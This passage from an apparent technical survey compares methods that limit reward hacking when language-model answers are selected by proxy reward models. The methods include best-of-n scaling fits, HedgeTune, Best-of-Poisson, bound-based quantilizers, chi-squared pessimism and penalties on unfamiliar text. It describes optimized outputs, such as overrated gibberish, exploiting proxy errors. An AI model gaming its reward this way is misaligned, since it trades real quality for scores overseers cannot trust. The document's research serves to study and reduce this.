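To test the law, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the source of true scores. They trained proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 of its comparisons, which covered up to 1,000 prompts from a public chat site. For each proxy, they tried best-of-n with up to 8,192 draws on new prompts and recorded the highest average true gain. They then compared four formulas for how this peak gain grows with M. These are the results for the smallest proxy:

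| Peak gain grows with | Share of variation explained (R²) |
|---|---|
| √(log M) | 0.992 |
| log M | 0.990 |
| √M | 0.803 |
| M | 0.571 |

The pattern was similar for the larger proxies and for policies that weight answers exponentially by proxy score, as under an ideal KL penalty. It also held when the experimenters added noise that changed 33.6% of the labels. Across all ten settings, √(log M) explained 94.7% to 99.2% of the variation.

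These results rule out growth in proportion to M or √M. They favor √(log M) over log M less strongly, because the two are almost linear functions of each other over this range of M. With noisy labels and the smallest proxy, log M fit slightly better. The fits also describe the *height* of the peak, while the advice about budgets concerns its *position*. Aouad and colleagues list human preferences and actual policy training as the next things to test.

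### Finding the turning point from a sample

*HedgeTune*, by Khalaf and colleagues, measures the peak directly. The designer collects a sample of answers, each with a proxy score and a true score. The true scores could come from a strong model that is too slow or expensive to use on every answer. Under the conditions given earlier, the true-performance curve has at most one turning point, so HedgeTune only has to find where the curve's slope is zero.

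For best-of-n, let u be an answer's place in the proxy's ranking, from 0 to 1, and r(u) the average true reward at that place. The slope is zero when

$$\int_0^1 r(u)\,(1+n\log u)\,u^{n-1}\,du=0.$$

The factor 1 + n log u is negative below u = e<sup>−1/n</sup> and positive above it, so raising n slightly moves probability from answers below this threshold to answers above it. The threshold is at about the 90th percentile for n = 10 and the 99th for n = 100. At the turning point, the true reward gained above the threshold equals the true reward lost below it.

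For example, the true reward r(u) = u − u<sup>10</sup>/2 rises until about the 84th percentile and then falls. The equation gives n = 6.3, which HedgeTune rounds to 6. The average true reward is 0.45 with one draw, 0.67 with six and 0.54 with a hundred. A moderate error in n does little harm here. Three draws would lose 16% of the gain from optimization, and twelve would lose 9%.

The method becomes less reliable as n grows. With n = 100, 63% of the selected answers come from the top 1% of the ranking, but a sample of 1,000 scored answers contains only ten from that range. A team that expects the peak at a large n therefore needs many more true scores, or has to score mainly the highest-ranked answers.

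HedgeTune also works for soft best-of-n, which draws n answers and picks one with probability proportional to exp(λ × score). HedgeTune adjusts λ until the true reward of the selected answers is no longer correlated with their place in the ranking.

A third method it can tune is *Best-of-Poisson*, invented by Khalaf and colleagues. It draws one answer, plus a number of extra answers sampled from a Poisson distribution with mean μ, and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Best-of-n has no level of pressure between those of one draw and two, but μ can take any positive value. At μ = 0.5, for example, the method draws only one answer 61% of the time.

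Best-of-Poisson also comes very close to the ideal policy under a KL penalty. At the same average proxy score, its KL divergence is at most 0.007 nats higher, provided that proxy scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Replacing each score with its place in the ranking gives them that spread. A team could use Best-of-Poisson to preview different penalty weights without training a separate model for each.

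Khalaf and colleagues first tested HedgeTune in the experiment with 60,000 answers to a single prompt, where they had made the proxy misleading for the answers it ranked highest. Even when the proxy was wrong about only the top 5% of answers, soft best-of-n with a tuned λ achieved about 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-n at around 50 draws or more.

They then trained small proxy reward models, with 44 million parameters, on between 10,000 and 80,000 comparisons labeled by a gold reward model. In some runs, they mislabeled 25% of the comparisons. They evaluated each proxy on 800 prompts, with 12,600 answers per prompt. When true reward rose and then fell, they could avoid the fall by tuning n, μ or λ. If optimizing a proxy lowers true reward at every level of pressure, the best setting is λ = 0, which leaves the reference policy unchanged.

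Without true scores for individual answers, a team can still try several settings and compare the results. In a typical case, described in *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026), experimenters tried a range of reward strengths, 1/β, on a validation set and kept the best value before reward hacking began. That value was 1.5 for one method of steering a language model as it writes and 0.5 for another. They suspect the second method needed a weaker reward because it applied a reward model trained on complete answers to unfinished ones, where its scores are less accurate.

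### Choosing a quantilizer's fraction from the proxy's error

One proposal, posted on an online forum, is to set a quantilizer's fraction q from a *generalization bound* instead of looking for the peak by trial and error. A generalization bound is a guaranteed limit on a model's average error on new cases of the same kind as those used to test it.

In the simplest version, the proxy overrates actions from the base distribution by at most k on average. In the earlier quantilizer example, with proxy scores spread evenly from 0 to 100, the guaranteed true value is then

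$$100-50q-\frac{k}{q},$$

which is highest at q = √(k/50). With k = 1, the best q is 0.14 and the guaranteed value is 85.9. If the proxy were a hundred times as accurate, with k = 0.01, the best q would be 0.014 and the guaranteed value 98.6. If k is 50 or more, q reaches 1 and the agent should simply imitate the base distribution.

The designer can estimate k by having people judge a random sample of base actions that were not used to train the proxy. Suppose 10,000 judgments give an average error of 1 point. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard statistical bound, the real average is below about 2.2 points with 95% confidence. Using 2.2 instead of 1 to allow for this uncertainty raises q from 0.14 to 0.21 and lowers the guarantee from 85.9 to 78.9.

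The full proposal replaces the single proxy score with a probability distribution over each action's true value. The bound then limits how wrong these estimates can be on average over the base distribution. The agent picks the policy with the best worst case across all true objectives consistent with that bound. This policy is often a quantilizer. But if the estimates for the highest-scoring actions are very uncertain, the best policy leaves those actions out, whereas Taylor's quantilizer always keeps them.

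Unlike the basic quantilizer, this gives a reason to choose a particular q, but it depends heavily on the base distribution. The bound covers only the kinds of action people sampled, and a tight bound would be hard to get if the base distribution contained every conceivable plan. A reader also worried that people would always be tempted to allow a little more optimization than the bound supports, because each small increase seems harmless, and that one of these increases would eventually do harm.

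Another reader pointed out that almost any way of holding back is the best response to some set of possible true objectives, so the designer has to decide which errors are plausible enough to guard against.

### Holding back where the proxy is unreliable

Best-of-n, quantilizers and KL penalties restrain all unusual answers in the same way, whether or not the proxy scores them wrongly. A designer who knew where the proxy fails could optimize less there and fully elsewhere.

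*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* explains why the number of draws is a clumsy way to control restraint. More draws improve the chance of finding a good answer, but they also bring in more answers that the proxy badly overrates. Let C measure how rare good answers are under the reference policy and ε be the proxy's typical error on that policy's answers. Apart from constants and logarithms, with rewards between 0 and 1, best-of-n falls short of a good policy by at most

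$$\frac{C}{n}+\varepsilon\sqrt{n}.$$

With C = 10 and ε = 0.01, both terms are 0.1 at 100 draws, for a total of 0.2. At 10,000 draws, the second term alone is 1, so the bound no longer guarantees anything.

The paper's alternative, *InferenceTimePessimism*, uses separate settings for computation and restraint. It approximates the ideal policy under a chi-squared penalty, in which an answer's probability is

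$$\pi(y)=\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,\max\!\left\{0,\ \frac{r(y)-\lambda}{\beta}\right\}.$$

The threshold λ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Above the threshold, an answer's weight grows in proportion to its score, while under a KL penalty it grows exponentially. In the same example, the best β gives a total shortfall of about 0.095 instead of 0.2. More draws then only improve the approximation, so the guarantee doesn't get worse as n grows.

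The invented summaries illustrate the difference. These settings all give nearly the same proxy score, about 3:

| Method | Gibberish | True value |
|---|---|---|
| KL penalty, β = 0.5 | 1.8% | 6.81 |
| Best-of-10 | 1.0% | 6.92 |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.1 | 1.0% | 6.93 |
| Chi-squared penalty, β = 0.81 | 0.4% | 7.01 |

The chi-squared penalty does best here because its weights rise slowly with reward. The reward model scores gibberish higher than a wordy summary, but gibberish gets only one and a half times the weight.

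In experiments with Phi-3-Mini, a small language model, the benefit depended on the reward model. On grade-school math, best-of-8,192 with the smallest of four reward models lowered accuracy by 5.6%, while InferenceTimePessimism raised it by 0.9%. With the largest reward model, best-of-n raised accuracy by 13.1% and InferenceTimePessimism by 12.4%. Many of the differences across tasks were not statistically significant. The comparison also favored InferenceTimePessimism, because the experimenters chose its best β but kept best-of-n at 8,192 draws.

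The ideal β is √(ε²/C), so a designer must either know both the proxy's error and how rare good answers are, or tune β on test questions. *From Curiosity to Caution* points out that InferenceTimePessimism still treats all unlikely answers alike. The method can therefore reject an answer that is unusual but better.

*From Curiosity to Caution* instead sets its penalty on unfamiliar text separately for each answer. A small network learns to predict the reward model's internal activity on the language model's ordinary answers. The penalty is larger when the network's prediction for a new answer is far off, because that answer is probably unlike the ones the reward model can judge well. Training the network requires only prompts and the language model's own answers, not true scores.

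A 3-billion-parameter Llama model generated the answers for the main tests. The table gives the percentage of problems it solved with 512 draws. The prediction network was trained only on grade-school math.

| Selection by | Grade-school math | Harder math | Varied reasoning tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 71.5 | 8.5 | 1.7 |
| Reward model minus penalty | 81.1 | 10.1 | 11.0 |
| Penalty alone | 80.3 | 11.9 | 22.1 |

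On grade-school math, ordinary best-of-n peaked at 79.3% before falling to 71.5%. With the penalty, accuracy peaked at 82.6% and was still 81.1% at 512 draws, so choosing too large an n did much less damage. On the two harder sets, the best policy was to ignore the reward model and pick the most familiar-looking answer. Part of the benefit may come from formatting, since the paper's example of a successful penalty is an answer that didn't follow the required format.

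Some unfamiliar answers are good. In the summaries example, the terse, excellent summaries are rare too, so a penalty on unusual text could affect them as well as gibberish. The same could happen to a new proof or an unexpected drug candidate, where backing off already loses the most value.

The right amount of restraint may also differ from prompt to prompt. *Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) adjusts it automatically based on how many answers score close to the maximum. When high scores are rare, the method uses nearly exponential weights to take advantage of the few answers that stand out. When many answers score near the top, it moves toward the linear weights of InferenceTimePessimism. In experiments on math, multiple-choice questions and human preferences, it reached higher true rewards than InferenceTimePessimism and avoided the decline seen with best-of-n.

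Hsu and colleagues warn that their estimate is noisy with fewer than about 50 answers per prompt, and that the formula for using it to decide how far to back off is a rule of thumb. A more basic limit is that the method uses only proxy scores. A perfect proxy and a useless one can produce the same spread of scores, so the spread alone can't show how far to trust the scores.

Another option is to back off from particular reward models rather than particular answers or prompts. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) combines several reward models and calibrates the weight of each. In tests on math and on questions about images, this reduced reward hacking without lowering performance.

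Each approach replaces the unknown peak with something else the designer has to know:

| Approach | What the designer needs |
|---|---|
| Fixed number of draws or KL budget | The peak from an earlier run with a similar proxy, adjusted for the amount of data |
| HedgeTune | True scores for a sample of answers, including many near the top of the ranking |
| Quantilizer with q from a bound | A trusted base distribution and a limit on the proxy's average error there |
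| InferenceTimePessimism | The proxy's error and the rarity of good answers, or test questions for choosing β |
| Penalty on unfamiliar answers | A sample of ordinary answers, and some true scores to choose the penalty's strength |
| Best-of-Tails | At least about 50 scored answers per prompt, and test questions for choosing its settings |

A designer can combine targeted and uniform restraint. If a detector recognizes gibberish in the summaries example, the designer can raise n as far as the computing budget allows, and the true value approaches 7.00. If the detector misses it, unlimited draws produce nothing but gibberish, while a limit of ten draws still keeps it to 1% of the output. When the detector works, that limit would lower the true value by only about 0.02 points, a small loss in exchange for protection if the detector fails.
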